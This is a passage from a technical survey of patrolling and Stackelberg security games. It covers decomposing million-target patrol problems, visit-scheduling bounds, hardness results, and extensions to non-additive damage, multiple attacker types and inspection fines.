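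The largest real-world example was a network of 18 cash machines in Montreal. Increasing the number of memory states from one to four raised the best protection from 64 to 81, on a scale with a maximum of about 200 (the value of the most important machine), and increased the time per run from 5 seconds to about 21 minutes. Regstar handles the longer journeys between cash machines directly. An earlier algorithm, which Klaška, Kučera, Lamser and Řehák published in 2018, could handle about 100 positions, but only if every move took one time unit, so it would have needed more than 3,000 extra positions to represent those journeys.

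Klaška and colleagues consider 20 to 30 targets enough for practical use, since one patroller can't protect many more than that. This is reasonable for guards and police cars, but not for a server that can visit thousands of targets at each step.

Until recently, people also had to decide how much memory to give each position. Giving every position the same amount is wasteful, and Kůr and colleagues report that the algorithms reach their limits at about 10 states per position. The best amount depends on the attack lengths as well as the map. In one of their examples, three targets surround a central point, each one step away. If every attack takes six steps, the patroller can visit the targets in turn and needs three memory states at the centre, one for each target that could come next. If an attack takes four steps at target 1 and eight at the others, the patroller has to return to target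 1 after every visit to target 2 or 3, which requires four states at the centre and two at target 1.

The method starts with one memory state at each position and runs an optimiser such as Regstar. It then estimates how many different behaviours at each position would improve the result, adds memory accordingly and runs the optimiser again, repeating these steps until the strategy stops improving. In nearly all the tests it did better than giving every position equal memory, and it matched the results of memory that experts had assigned by hand.

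This makes better use of memory but doesn't reduce the number of possible moves. Even with one state per target, a million fully connected targets have 10¹² possible moves. The worst-case bound for one pass through step 2 of Regstar grows with the number of targets times the cube of the number of moves, which comes to at least 10⁴² operations.

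## How can a patrolling game with millions of targets be split into parts?

The polynomial program for a patrolling game is huge because it contains a transition probability for every pair of targets. If patrollers can jump from any target to any other in one step, the defender doesn't need those probabilities, because a target's protection depends on the visits it gets during an attack, not on where the patroller came from.

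In 2018, Brázdil and colleagues built an algorithm on this fact. It divides the targets into small sets and has patrollers rotate within each set, while a random draw at every step decides which sets get a patroller. The defender solves a few equations to find the odds for that draw. The number of equations depends on the number of target types and barely on the number of targets.

### What the game assumes

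A central server directs k patrollers. At each step it can send them to any k targets, and every visit takes the same time. Each target has a value and an attack length d. As in other patrolling games, the attacker sees every visit so far, here perhaps by analysing network traffic, and attacks once. The game is zero-sum.

A visit during an attack stops it with probability p. In software protection p is 1, because an update forces the attacker to start again even if the attack is never detected. With cameras p is lower, because image analysis sometimes misses an intruder. Assuming that every visit takes the same time is a fair simplification for cameras too, because a quick check sorts each image as harmless or suspicious, and separate hardware can examine the suspicious ones without delaying the patrol.

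The algorithm also relies on many targets having the same value and attack length. Brázdil and colleagues argue that this is normal in large networks, where attack times fall within a small range and targets have a few levels of importance.

### How much protection is possible?

Counting visits gives an upper limit on protection. Suppose one patroller guards three equally valuable targets, with an attack length of two and p = 1, and catches any attack with probability at least s. Each target must then get at least s visits on average in any two steps, so the three targets together need at least 3s visits. The patroller makes only two visits in that time, so s can't be more than 2/3.

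Brázdil and colleagues used this argument in 2015 for one patroller and any mix of attack lengths. A target with attack length d takes up s/d of a patroller's time, so with k patrollers, s is at most k divided by the sum of 1/d over all targets. A hundred patrollers guarding a million targets, each with an attack length of 1,000, can catch at most one attack in ten.

When targets differ in value, the calculation is almost the same as in the static game. Let Q be the average number of visits a target gets during an attack. If p = 1, the expected damage is at least value × (1 − Q). Setting this bound to a threshold q gives the static coverage formula, with Q in place of coverage. The difference is that Q visits take up only Q/d of a patroller. The limit on protection is the lowest threshold at which these fractions add up to no more than k patrollers.

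If p is less than 1, repeated visits also help, because an attack survives c visits with probability (1 − p)ᶜ. Each extra visit reduces the danger by less than the one before, so the defender should keep the number of visits as steady as possible. An average of 1.4 visits, for example, should mean one certain visit and a second with probability 0.4. If w is the whole part of Q and f is the fraction, the expected damage is at least

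value × (1 − p)ʷ × (1 − p × f)

The 2018 bound sets this equal to q at every target worth protecting and requires Q/d to sum to k. It holds for every strategy, including those with unlimited memory.

The published proof wrongly multiplies the chances of missing the target at each step. This is valid only if the visits are independent, and they aren't when a patroller alternates between two targets. The bound is still correct, because the argument for a steady number of visits doesn't need independence.

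### Why the patrol follows a clock

In a modular strategy, the choice of targets depends only on the current position in a repeating cycle, whose length is the least common multiple of the attack lengths. The server needs a counter but no record of past visits.

Strategies that ignore the past are easy to combine. Suppose targets 1 and 2 share a patroller with the rest of the network. At each step, the patroller comes to this pair with probability 0.6, and an attack takes two steps. Under a clock rule, a patroller who comes to the pair visits target 1 at odd steps and target 2 at even steps. Any two consecutive steps include one odd step, so the patroller catches an attack on target 1 with probability 0.6.

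Suppose the patroller chooses by history instead of by the clock, visiting whichever of the two targets it did not visit last. This would produce the same alternating patrol if the patroller never left the pair. But the patroller does leave, and the attacker can strike target 1 just after a visit there. The next visit to the pair will be to target 2, so the patroller catches the attack only if it comes to the pair at both steps, which has probability 0.36.

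The general reason, according to Brázdil and colleagues, is that a set may have several patrollers at one step and none at the next, so the visits it gets may not form a history that its strategy was designed for. A clock keeps running while the patrollers are elsewhere. The server makes a new draw at each step, so the attacker learns nothing about the next visit by watching earlier ones.

The patroller can also combine sets with different attack lengths. In the earlier game with two targets of attack length 2 and three of attack length 3, the patroller tosses a coin at each step to choose between a rotation of the two and a rotation of the three. Every attack spans exactly one of its target's turns in the rotation, and the coin selects that rotation half the time, so the patroller catches half of all attacks. The limit is 1/(2/2 + 3/3), which is also a half.

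### Three targets and one patroller

In the earlier game with three equal targets and an attack length of two, choosing a target uniformly at random at each step catches 5/9 of attacks. Forbidding the patroller from visiting the same target twice in a row makes the patrol worse, because an attacker who strikes just after a visit then knows that the next step is safe, and the patroller returns at the second step only half the time.

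The algorithm splits the targets into {1, 2} and {3}. At each step, the patroller visits the pair with probability x and target 3 with probability 1 − x. Turns alternate between targets 1 and 2, and a visit to the pair goes to the target whose turn it is. An attack on target 1 or 2 spans one of that target's turns, so the patroller catches it with probability x. An attack on target 3 succeeds only if the patroller visits the pair twice, so the patroller catches it with probability 1 − x². All three targets are equally protected when x = 1 − x², which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

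| Strategy | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Never visit the same target twice in a row | 50.0% |
| Choose uniformly among all three | 55.6% |
| Composed strategy | 61.8% |
| Upper bound | 66.7% |

The composed strategy falls short of the bound because, in about 15 per cent of attacks on target 3, it visits the target twice and the second visit is wasted. No strategy can do better in this game, so the bound is too high. Brázdil and colleagues reported in 2015 that a bachelor's thesis by T. Lamser proves the composed strategy optimal for any number of equal targets when an attack takes two steps.

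### Six targets and two patrollers

The second example from 2018 has six targets, all with an attack length of two, and p is again 1. Two targets are worth 6, two are worth 3 and two are worth 2. The algorithm puts each pair of equal targets in its own set, and visits to a set alternate between its two targets. At each step, two of the three sets get a patroller.

An attack on any target includes exactly one of its turns, so the attack succeeds if the set has no patroller at that step. The defender wants the expected damage to be equal everywhere, which requires these probabilities:

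| Set | Value of each target | Chance of a patroller at each step | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 6 | 5/6 | 6 × 1/6 = 1 |
| {3, 4} | 3 | 2/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| {5, 6} | 2 | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

The chances add up to 2, the number of patrollers. The upper bound also gives a threshold of 1, so no strategy can do better.

The server still has to choose two sets at each step with these odds. Brázdil and colleagues send patrollers to the first two sets with probability 1/2, to the first and last with probability 1/3, and to the last two with probability 1/6. Comb sampling, the method for static assignments, chooses these pairs with the same probabilities if it treats the first, second and last sets as single targets with coverage of 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2.

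### Full sets and leftovers

For a larger game, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the targets by type, so that every target in a group has the same value and attack length d.
2. Cut each group into full sets of exactly d targets. If any targets remain, put them in one smaller set.
3. Calculate the average number of patrollers, E, that each set should have.
4. At each step, draw the number of patrollers for every set, which is always E rounded down or up.
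5. Within each set, send the patrollers to the targets whose turn it is.

In a full set, the patrollers occupy neighbouring targets on a circle of d targets, and all move forward one target at each step. Each position in the line of patrollers therefore passes every target exactly once during an attack. If E is 1.4, one position always has a patroller and the next has one with probability 0.4. Every target then gets one certain visit and a second with probability 0.4, which is the ideal pattern from the upper bound. The strategy therefore reaches the bound, and is optimal, in a game made up entirely of full sets.

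A leftover set has r targets, where r is less than d. The patrollers go round it as many times as they can in d steps and spend any remaining steps on targets chosen at random. With w and f now the whole part and fraction of E, the expected damage is

value × (1 − p)^(w × ⌊d/r⌋) × (1 − p × f)^⌊d/r⌋ × (1 − p × E/r)^(d mod r)

where ⌊d/r⌋ is the number of complete rounds and d mod r is the number of steps left after them. For example, with two leftover targets and an attack length of five, a patroller makes two rounds in four steps and chooses at random at the fifth. If p = 1 and the set has a patroller 40 per cent of the time, each target gets one visit per attack on average. Ideally timed, that would catch every attack. Here an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288, because some attacks meet two or three visits and others meet none.

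Leftovers matter a great deal in the three-target game, where one target in three is left over. They matter less as a game grows, because each type has at most one leftover set, always with fewer than d targets. Brázdil and colleagues make this precise by comparing a game with two others, one with slightly fewer targets of each type and one with slightly more, both with only full sets. The algorithm solves these two games optimally, and the protection possible in each becomes almost identical as the numbers of targets grow. The method therefore comes closer to the optimum in larger games.

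### Sharing the patrollers among the sets

The algorithm finds E for each set by solving equations that make the expected damage the same in every set and the values of E add up to k. If the solution gives a set a negative number of patrollers, its targets are worth so little that they need no protection. The algorithm then removes that set and solves the equations again, as the static method gives no coverage to targets below the threshold.

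Rounding E only to the nearest whole numbers keeps the visits steady. A set with an average of one patroller could instead have none half the time and two the other half, but then some attacks would get a wasted second visit and others would get no visit.

Full sets of the same type have identical equations, so the algorithm needs only one system of equations for all of them, plus at most one more for that type's leftover set.

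### The test with 23 million cameras

Brázdil and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated surveillance system with three types of target and 6,000 patrollers. Processing an image took one time step of 0.1 seconds, and each visit had a 0.7 probability of detecting an intrusion. The table shows how the algorithm divides the smallest game, which had 7.8 million targets. The last two columns follow from the algorithm's equations.

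| Value | Time an attack takes | Steps | Targets | Full sets | Left over | Patrollers, on average | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20 seconds | 200 | 7,000,000 | 35,000 | 0 | 5,764 | 12% |
| $130,000 | 2 minutes | 1,200 | 500,000 | 416 | 800 | 190 | 32% |
| $400,000 | 15 minutes | 9,000 | 300,000 | 33 | 3,000 | 46 | 78% |

There are 35,451 sets but only five distinct equations for them, three for the full sets and two for the leftovers. One more equation adds up the patrollers. A positional strategy for a single patroller in the same game would have about 6 × 10¹³ transition probabilities.

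The test covered 200 games. The number of targets of each type rose in small steps to three times the figures in the table, so the largest game had more than 23 million targets. Maple, a mathematics program, solved each game's equations in less than a second on an average PC. The protection was always within one dollar of the upper bound. For 7.8 million targets, the formulas give a gap of about 27 cents, because the two leftover sets together waste roughly 0.14 of a patroller.

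Even a schedule close to the bound leaves the cameras unsafe, because there are too few patrollers for any schedule to protect them well. In the smallest game, the attacker can still expect to do about $88,500 of damage. Around 180 patrollers can hold the damage to $100,000 by guarding the two more valuable types of target. The other 5,800 or so reduce it by only another $11,500, because they have to watch seven million targets, each of which an intruder can attack in 20 seconds.

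Carrying out the strategy should also take little computation, though Brázdil and colleagues give no timings for it. With comb sampling, the server places 6,000 evenly spaced points on a line at each step. Full sets of the same type have the same length on that line, so the server can find the set at each point with a single division. The clock cycle is 18,000 steps, or half an hour.

### How much better than random visits?

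Brázdil and colleagues compared their new strategies with a simple one that chooses targets at random at every step, with fixed odds that protect all targets equally. In the games with 6,000 patrollers, the simple strategy fell short of the upper bound by $157 to $740. The largest gap is less than 1 per cent of the expected damage, so the paper somewhat overstates the improvement in these games when it calls the new strategies "substantially better".

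The difference was larger in a separate test, in which Brázdil and colleagues fixed the number of targets at 7.8 million and calculated how many patrollers each method needs to reach a given level of protection. The new algorithm never needed more than one patroller above the theoretical minimum, while the random strategy needed about 25 per cent more on average.

That figure applies to a much smaller problem than the full set of targets, because only the 300,000 most valuable ones needed any patrollers. The paper defines protection as the value of the most valuable target, $400,000, minus the expected damage. The test stopped at a protection level of $270,000, so the defender could accept $130,000 of damage, and an attack on either of the less valuable types of target can never do more damage than that. By the paper's formulas, the theoretical minimum number of patrollers was never more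 than 33.

At the top of that range, the random strategy needs about 54 patrollers. To match the new algorithm's protection in the smallest game with 6,000 patrollers, it needs only about 7 per cent more. When patrollers are scarce, two rarely reach the same target during one attack, so random visits waste little. The waste grows with the level of protection, so the algorithm is most useful to defenders who have enough patrollers to catch a large share of attacks.

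### From 23 million to hundreds of millions

Brázdil and colleagues claim in their abstract that the algorithm can quickly handle hundreds of millions of targets. The same claim appears in the shorter conference version, Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák's *Solving Patrolling Problems in the Internet Environment*, but the largest game in either version has about 23 million targets.

The claim is still convincing because the equations barely change with size. Multiplying every group in the smallest game by 100 gives 780 million targets, but the leftover sets still have 800 and 3,000 targets, so there are still five distinct equations. The only difference is that each full set now represents 100 times as many copies.

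The 2015 algorithm handles one patroller and treats leftover steps more carefully. When a rotation doesn't fit exactly into the attack length, the algorithm treats the remaining steps as a smaller patrolling game and splits that game too, much as Euclid's algorithm takes repeated remainders to find a greatest common divisor.

Brázdil and colleagues deliberately chose an awkward case, with about 7 × 10¹⁷ equal targets and an attack length of about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ steps. It needed 30 equations, which Maple solved in a fraction of a second. The resulting strategy catches 5.2475 per cent of attacks, against an upper bound of 5.2479 per cent. No real network is like this, since at ten visits a second the attack would take more than 100 million years. But the test shows that the difficulty depends on how the number of targets divides by the attack length, so a game with many more targets can need fewer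 equations.

### Schedules for an attacker who can't see the visits

A different game for computer networks also reduces to spacing out visits. In *Quasi-regular sequences and optimal schedules for security games* (Kempe, Schulman and Tamuz, 2016), a single defender takes one unit of time to move between any two targets. The attacker chooses a target and how long to stay. If the attacker leaves before the defender arrives, the gain is the target's value times the length of the stay, and otherwise it is zero. This might describe an intruder who copies data from a server for as long as it seems safe.

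These games differ mainly in what the attacker can see. *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who always know where the patroller is, attackers who watch one site and strike when the patroller leaves it, and attackers who see nothing during the game. Brázdil and colleagues assume that the attacker sees everything. In the game of Kempe and colleagues, the attacker knows the probability distribution the schedule is drawn from but sees none of the visits.

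Suppose the values add up to 1 and no target is worth more than half the total. Ideally, the defender would visit a target of value a exactly every 1/a steps, from a random starting point. An attacker who stays for time t then gets away with probability 1 − a × t, and the expected gain is a × t × (1 − a × t). At every target, this gain reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the attacker stays for half the gap between visits. Kempe and colleagues proved that no schedule can keep the attacker's maximum expected gain below 1/4.

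Perfect spacing is often impossible. With values of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the defender would have to visit one target every second step and another every third step, and some of these visits would fall on the same step. Kempe and colleagues found that a schedule is still optimal if it gives each target its ideal share of visits and is 2-quasi-regular, meaning that the longest gap between visits to each target is at most twice the shortest. The attacker's best stay, half the average gap, is then never longer than the shortest gap, so the uneven spacing gives the attacker no advantage.

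To build such a schedule, the algorithm first rounds the shares of visits at random, so that all but at most one are powers of two and each share is still right on average. In the example, it produces one of two repeating patterns:

| Pattern | Probability | Share of visits to each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2/3 | 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 |

Target 2 gets a quarter of the visits a third of the time and three-eighths the rest of the time, an average of a third. The gaps between its visits are always 2 or 4 steps, and those for target 3 are 4 or 8. Once the shares are powers of two, the pattern is easy to construct. The algorithm divides the targets into two groups that each need half the visits, alternates between the groups, and splits each group again in the same way. This method also breaks the game into parts, but it doesn't depend on large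 groups of identical targets.

Kempe and colleagues also give a simpler schedule that doesn't split the game. The defender marks out a circle of circumference 1 with one arc per target, each as long as the target's value, and picks a random starting point. At each step, the defender moves the point round the circle by the golden ratio, about 1.618, and visits the target whose arc it lands on. The gaps between visits to any target have at most three different lengths, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. The attacker gains at most 0.6 per cent more than under an optimal schedule.

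If the patroller chooses each visit independently at random, keeping each target's average share of visits the same, the attacker can gain up to 47 per cent more than the optimum. The loss is greatest when every target's share is tiny, as in a network with a million similar targets. Random visits tend to bunch together and leave long gaps, and an attacker who arrives at an arbitrary moment is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one.

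Good spacing, by contrast, gets easier as the shares shrink. In *Quasi-Regular Sequences*, Frisch, Hann-Caruthers and Vahidi Ferdowsi (2019) proved that the ratio between the longest and shortest gaps can be made as close to 1 as desired if every target's share is small enough. They also answered a question left open by Kempe and colleagues, proving that a fixed 2-quasi-regular sequence always exists for a finite number of targets, without any random choice between patterns.

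These schedules would fail against the attacker in the surveillance game if that attacker could also choose how long to stay. When visits are perfectly regular, an attacker who sees the defender leave can stay for almost the whole gap without risk, and so gains nearly 1 instead of 1/4.

### Is splitting unavoidable?

Brázdil and colleagues conclude that a decomposition like theirs "seems unavoidable when the number of vertices reaches a certain threshold," where each vertex is a target. They don't prove this or say what the threshold is.

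They are right about programs built on transition probabilities, which most earlier patrolling research used, but a mathematical program can compute the upper bound without them. It needs only one unknown per target, the average number of visits during an attack. For p = 1, this program is the static game's zero-sum linear program with each target's coverage divided by its attack length, and current solvers can handle it at a million targets. For smaller p, the damage formula is a series of straight lines, which a linear program can also represent.

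The solver's answer would still be a list of visit frequencies, which the defender would have to turn into a patrol. The rotations do this for targets that come in large groups. The golden-ratio schedule does it for any list of frequencies without splitting the game, but only against an attacker who can't see the visits. So for very large networks, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the defender has to give up choosing a separate probability for every move between two targets. Splitting the game into sets is one way to do that.

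## Which games cannot be split so easily?

The methods in the last few sections can split a game because little links its targets except the guards they share. Many real games link their targets in other ways, such as through schedules. Some links add almost no difficulty for the defender. With others, such as a road network that limits where patrollers can go, the defender has no method that both carries a guarantee and works at a million targets.

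### Targets that are all different

Targets in a static game need not be alike, because the threshold formula gives each target its own coverage. The patrolling algorithm, however, rotates patrollers within sets of targets that share a value and an attack length. Brázdil and colleagues say it works well when there are few distinct values and lengths compared with the number of targets. If every target has a different value, each set contains only one target, and the patrol is no better than random visits.

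One remedy is to round the values up to a scale on which each level is 1 per cent above the one before. A target's expected damage is its value times the chance that an attack succeeds, so rounding raises it by at most 1 per cent under any patrol. The best patrol for the true values therefore does at most 1 per cent more damage when measured with the rounded values. The best patrol for the rounded values does no more damage than that, and its true damage is no higher because values were only rounded up. So the defender loses at most 1 per cent by rounding. About 695 levels are enough for all values from 1 to 1,000, since 1.01⁶⁹⁵ is just over 1,000.

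The defender has to round attack lengths down, because a patrol that protects a target against a short attack protects it at least as well against a longer one. Rounding down increases the number of patrollers needed. A target that needs Q visits during an attack of length d takes up Q/d of a patroller, so treating 1,199 steps as 1,000 raises that fraction by about 20 per cent. In the smallest surveillance game from the previous section, attacks took 200, 1,200 or 9,000 steps. Treating them all as 200 steps would require about 9,000 patrollers instead of 6,000 for the same protection.

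Using fine levels for both attack length and value produces too many types. Attack lengths from 1 to 1,000 steps need about 290 levels to keep the rounding error within 1 per cent. Combined with 695 levels of value, these give over 200,000 possible types. A game with a million targets would then average about five targets per type, so most sets would be leftovers.

Sorting avoids this problem. Suppose a visit always stops an attack. For each attack length d, the defender sorts the targets from most to least valuable and cuts the list into blocks of d neighbours. Patrollers rotate within each block, which gets enough visits to protect its most valuable target. If the last block is short, the empty places in its rotation get no visits. The waste in a block is at most the difference between the visits that its most and least valuable targets need. No target in the next block needs more visits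 than the least valuable target in this one, so the differences add up to at most the visits that the most valuable target of all needs, which is never more than one.

The defender therefore needs at most one extra patroller for each attack length, however many different values there are. With 290 levels of attack length and a theoretical minimum of 6,000 patrollers, rounding and sorting together add at most about 6 per cent to that minimum. If visits sometimes miss an intruder, the most valuable target may need several visits during an attack, and the number of extra patrollers for each attack length can rise to that number of visits.

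### Patrollers who can't go everywhere

Guards and drones have to travel, so their next target depends on where they are now. The clock-based strategies fail in these games because a random draw may send a patroller to a set too far away to reach in one step.

Brázdil and colleagues (2015) give a short proof that such games are hard. Suppose a network has n positions, every position is a target and every attack takes n steps. One patroller can catch every attack only by following a route that visits each position once and returns to the start. Finding out whether a network has such a route, called a Hamiltonian cycle, is NP-hard. If it has none, any n steps miss at least one target, so an attacker who picks a target at random succeeds with probability at least 1/n. An algorithm that could always calculate the best possible protection to within less than 1/n would therefore determine whether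 the route exists.

At a million targets, this argument rules out an accuracy only if it is finer than one in a million, which no defender needs. It also rules out any guarantee that the damage stays within a fixed multiple of the minimum, because the minimum may be zero.

Travel times and different deadlines make even a perfect patrol harder to find. *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete* (Ho and Ouaknine, 2014) considers a drone that must keep returning to each target before that target's deadline runs out. It proves that deciding whether a suitable route exists is PSPACE-complete, correcting an earlier claim that the one-drone problem is only NP-complete. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

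The difficulty comes from having to visit the targets repeatedly, since visiting each one once before a deadline is only NP-complete. In Ho and Ouaknine's construction, each lap of the drone's route represents a set of true-or-false choices, and the deadlines force each lap to be consistent with the one before. The route may therefore need a long series of different laps before it can repeat.

Brázdil and colleagues also proved that an optimal patrol always exists and gave an exponential-time algorithm that comes as close to it as desired. For ten positions, attacks of up to ten steps and an error of 0.01, the leading term in their bound on the running time is about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ operations.

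But a network can be good enough without being fully connected. Suppose one patroller guards a million equal targets, each with an attack length of 1,000. The defender can divide the targets into 1,000 groups of 1,000, arrange the groups in a circle, and have the patroller choose a random target from the next group at each step. During any attack, the patroller visits the target's group exactly once, and so catches one attack in 1,000, the upper limit for any network. This patrol uses only the links from each group to the next, about a billion links, compared with a trillion in a fully connected network.

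Recognising such a structure in an existing network is difficult. Brázdil and colleagues proved that, when the number of targets with each attack length is a multiple of that length, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network allows as much protection as a fully connected one. The problem remains NP-complete even if every attack takes three steps, but it can be solved in polynomial time if every attack takes two. A defender who can design the network, such as the operator of a data centre, can avoid this problem by including the necessary links.

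Everyone else has to rely on heuristics, which are still limited to small maps. Kůr and colleagues tested theirs on more than 50 networks, running each method 200 times for three minutes and allowing at most 300 combinations of position and memory state. Their random terrains had at most 41 positions. Giving each position as many memory states as it has outgoing links worked best on office buildings and airports but poorly on highly connected maps, where it creates too many states.

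A defender with many patrollers can give each of them a separate district. With 25 targets per district, a million targets become 40,000 small games that computers can work on at the same time. The defender gives up whatever the patrollers could gain by helping one another across district boundaries, and nobody has a general bound on that loss.

### Damage that doesn't add up

Attacking two targets together may do much more damage than the sum of what each attack would do alone. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives the example of a network of 20 computers. The network's value is the sum of the squares of the number of computers in each connected part, so the intact network is worth 20² = 400.

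Knocking out computer 1 leaves 19 connected computers, worth 361, so the damage is 39. The same is true of computer 2. But knocking out both splits the network into two parts of nine computers, worth 81 each, so the damage is 238, far more than the 78 from adding the separate damages. For computers 3 and 4, the joint damage is slightly less than the sum of the separate damages.

| Attack | Sum of separate damages | Actual damage |
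|---|---|---|
| Computers 1 and 2 | 78 | 238 |
| Computers 3 and 4 | 150 | 142 |

Suppose the defender can protect one of these pairs at a time. A defender who adds up the separate damages protects computers 1 and 2 only 34 per cent of the time, instead of the optimal 63 per cent. This raises the expected damage from 89 to 157, because the attacker targets the less protected pair.

In such games, a coverage vector doesn't contain enough information. The damage depends on how often computers 1 and 2 are both unprotected on the same day, which their separate coverages don't determine. The defender has to track combinations of targets.

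Wang and Shroff proved that if the attacker can hit at most a fixed number of targets, a zero-sum game needs only a polynomial number of unknowns. This is far fewer than one for each defensive assignment, but even if the attacker can hit only two targets, a million targets have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. They also extended Xu's theorem, showing that solving the game is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to finding the best pure strategy when the score can include bonuses and penalties for combinations of targets.

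The difficulty of that search depends on the combinations. Wang and Shroff say it can be done in polynomial time on networks that are trees or have few links. A defender of a very large system should therefore find out which targets depend on one another, since a few thousand linked pairs are far easier to handle than all possible pairs.

### More than one type of attacker

The threshold method assigns enough coverage that no target offers a single attacker an expected payoff above a common threshold. A thief and a saboteur value targets differently, so each has a separate threshold, and coverage chosen to deter the thief can leave some targets attractive to the saboteur.

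In the game with one guard and three targets, suppose the thief values the targets at 10, 6 and 2, and the saboteur values them at 2, 2 and 8. The attacker is equally likely to be either one, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Coverage | Thief's best payoff | Saboteur's best payoff | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the thief: (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 | 8.00 | 5.88 |
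| Best against the saboteur: (0.11, 0.11, 0.78) | 8.89 | 1.78 | 5.33 |
| Best against both: (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 6.00 | 3.20 | 4.60 |

This game is still easy because it is zero-sum. Given a threshold for each of the two attackers, the coverage of each target is the higher of the two coverages that the thresholds require. The targets separate as before, and the defender searches over two numbers instead of one. With many types, a linear program can find the thresholds. A million targets and 100 types would give it about 100 million rows and 200 million nonzero entries, which is within the range GPU solvers have handled.

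Games are much harder to solve when the defender's losses differ from the attackers' gains. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) proved in *Catcher-Evader Games* that finding the defender's best strategy to commit to is then NP-hard, even if each attacker strikes only one target and all payoffs are small numbers.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called satisfiability into a security game. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. In the game, each variable and its negation become two separate targets, and the defender has one guard per variable. A permanent guard at a target means its statement is false. Some attacker types reward the defender for each permanent guard. Others do enormous damage if both a variable and its negation have any coverage, or if every statement in a clause does. The defender can reach a certain payoff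 only if the puzzle has a solution.

The proof needs 3v + w attacker types for v variables and w clauses, so it does not rule out a fast method for two or three types. The multiple-LP method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of types, but with a million targets it is far too slow even for two.

A Nash equilibrium, which suits attackers who can't observe the defence, may be easier to find. Li and colleagues' algorithm adds guards gradually, like the 2011 algorithm by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr for a single attacker type. When several targets are tied, it solves network-flow problems to divide the different attackers among them. Each round takes polynomial time, and the algorithm needed few rounds in experiments, but the only limit they could prove on the number of rounds is exponential. They also showed that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as a standard matching problem,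 so a linear-time method like the one for a single attacker is unlikely.

The question was still open in October 2026. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the simplest version, in which each guard covers one target and each attacker strikes one. Conitzer points out that this reverses the usual pattern for two-player games written out in full, where the best commitment takes polynomial time to compute but a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard to find. An answer would help only some defenders, because with several attacker types a Nash strategy is generally not the best one to commit to.

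### Gradient methods when there are too many types

If the defender cannot compute an exact solution, it can start with any strategy and improve it step by step. This is difficult because a tiny change in coverage can make the attacker switch targets, so the defender's payoff has jumps where no gradient exists.

Amin, Singh and Wellman, in *Gradient Methods for Stackelberg Security Games*, replace the perfect attacker with one who sometimes makes mistakes. The chance of choosing a target is proportional to e^(η × payoff), where a larger η means a more accurate attacker. Their algorithm, STACKGRAD, repeats three steps:

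1. Draw a random attacker type, a target chosen by that attacker, and an assignment from the defender's current strategy.
2. Use the resulting payoff to estimate how a small change in each of the strategy's parameters would affect the defender.
3. Change the parameters in the direction that helps, and start again.

Each round uses only a sample of the attacker types, so the work per round doesn't grow with the number of types, which can be infinite. In the experiments, STACKGRAD's strategies were nearly as good as the exact solutions for games small enough to solve exactly. However, STACKGRAD is guaranteed only to approach a local optimum of the smoothed game, and Amin and colleagues left open when that optimum is also a good strategy for the original game.

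The choice of η matters when there are a million targets. With η = 10, a target worth 1 less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely to be attacked. But a million such targets together are about 45 times as likely to be attacked as the best one. The defender would be preparing for an attacker who almost never picks the best target. A higher η corrects this but brings back the abrupt changes the smoothing was meant to remove.

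The number of parameters can also be a problem. The simplest version of STACKGRAD gives every guard a separate probability for each target, so 10,000 guards and a million targets require 10 billion parameters. If the guards are interchangeable, the defender could instead adjust one coverage value per target, a million in all, and use comb sampling to produce the assignments.

### Attacks of unknown size

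The defender may be uncertain about the number of strikes as well as the type of attacker. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* models an attacker whose capacity changes from round to round, such as a hacker who gains control of more machines over time. The defender knows how likely each number of strikes is, but not how many will come next.

The integer program has a binary variable for every combination of target, attacker type and number of strikes, so a game with one attacker type, a million targets and up to ten strikes needs 10 million of them. For each number of strikes, the program also has a threshold that separates the targets the attacker chooses from the rest. An attacker with one more strike keeps the same targets and adds the next best, so the program requires each set of chosen targets to include the sets for fewer strikes.

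Trying every possible response instead is infeasible. Because the choices are nested, each response is an ordered list of targets, and solving a linear program gives the best coverage for a given list. With n targets and up to F strikes, each attacker type has at most nᶠ lists, or about 10¹⁸ for a million targets and three strikes. With several types, the defender has to consider every combination of their lists.

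The integer program also has ERASER's weakness. Suppose the attacker makes one strike. When the solver drops the whole-number requirement, it can spread both the coverage and the attack evenly, so that each target gets one millionth of both. The program replaces the product of a target's coverage and attack values with a new unknown that can be as large as the smaller value, also one millionth. It therefore counts the whole attack as covered, although the real chance of stopping it is one in a million. Under their default tolerances, solvers also accept values that small as 0.

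### Fines that work only above a certain level

Inspectors often try to deter many small offenders instead of stopping one attacker. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies an administrator who divides a limited number of inspectors among many locations and fines the people they catch, as in parking enforcement. Each offender decides only whether to cheat at one location and doesn't compare it with others, so the locations are linked only by the limited number of inspectors.

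The difficulty is that when everyone at a location gains the same amount from cheating, inspections have little effect until they are frequent enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then everyone stops. Choosing which locations to deter is like packing a bag with items of different sizes and values. Jalota and colleagues proved that finding the plan with the greatest benefit is NP-hard.

A greedy method puts the inspectors' time where it brings the most benefit per hour, but used alone it can fail badly. Suppose there is one inspector. Deterring people at location A takes a tenth of the inspector's time and is worth 2, while deterring them at location B takes all of it and is worth 10. The greedy method picks A, because its benefit per hour is twice as high, and then has too little time left for B. The simple fix is to compare the greedy plan with the best single location and use whichever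 is worth more.

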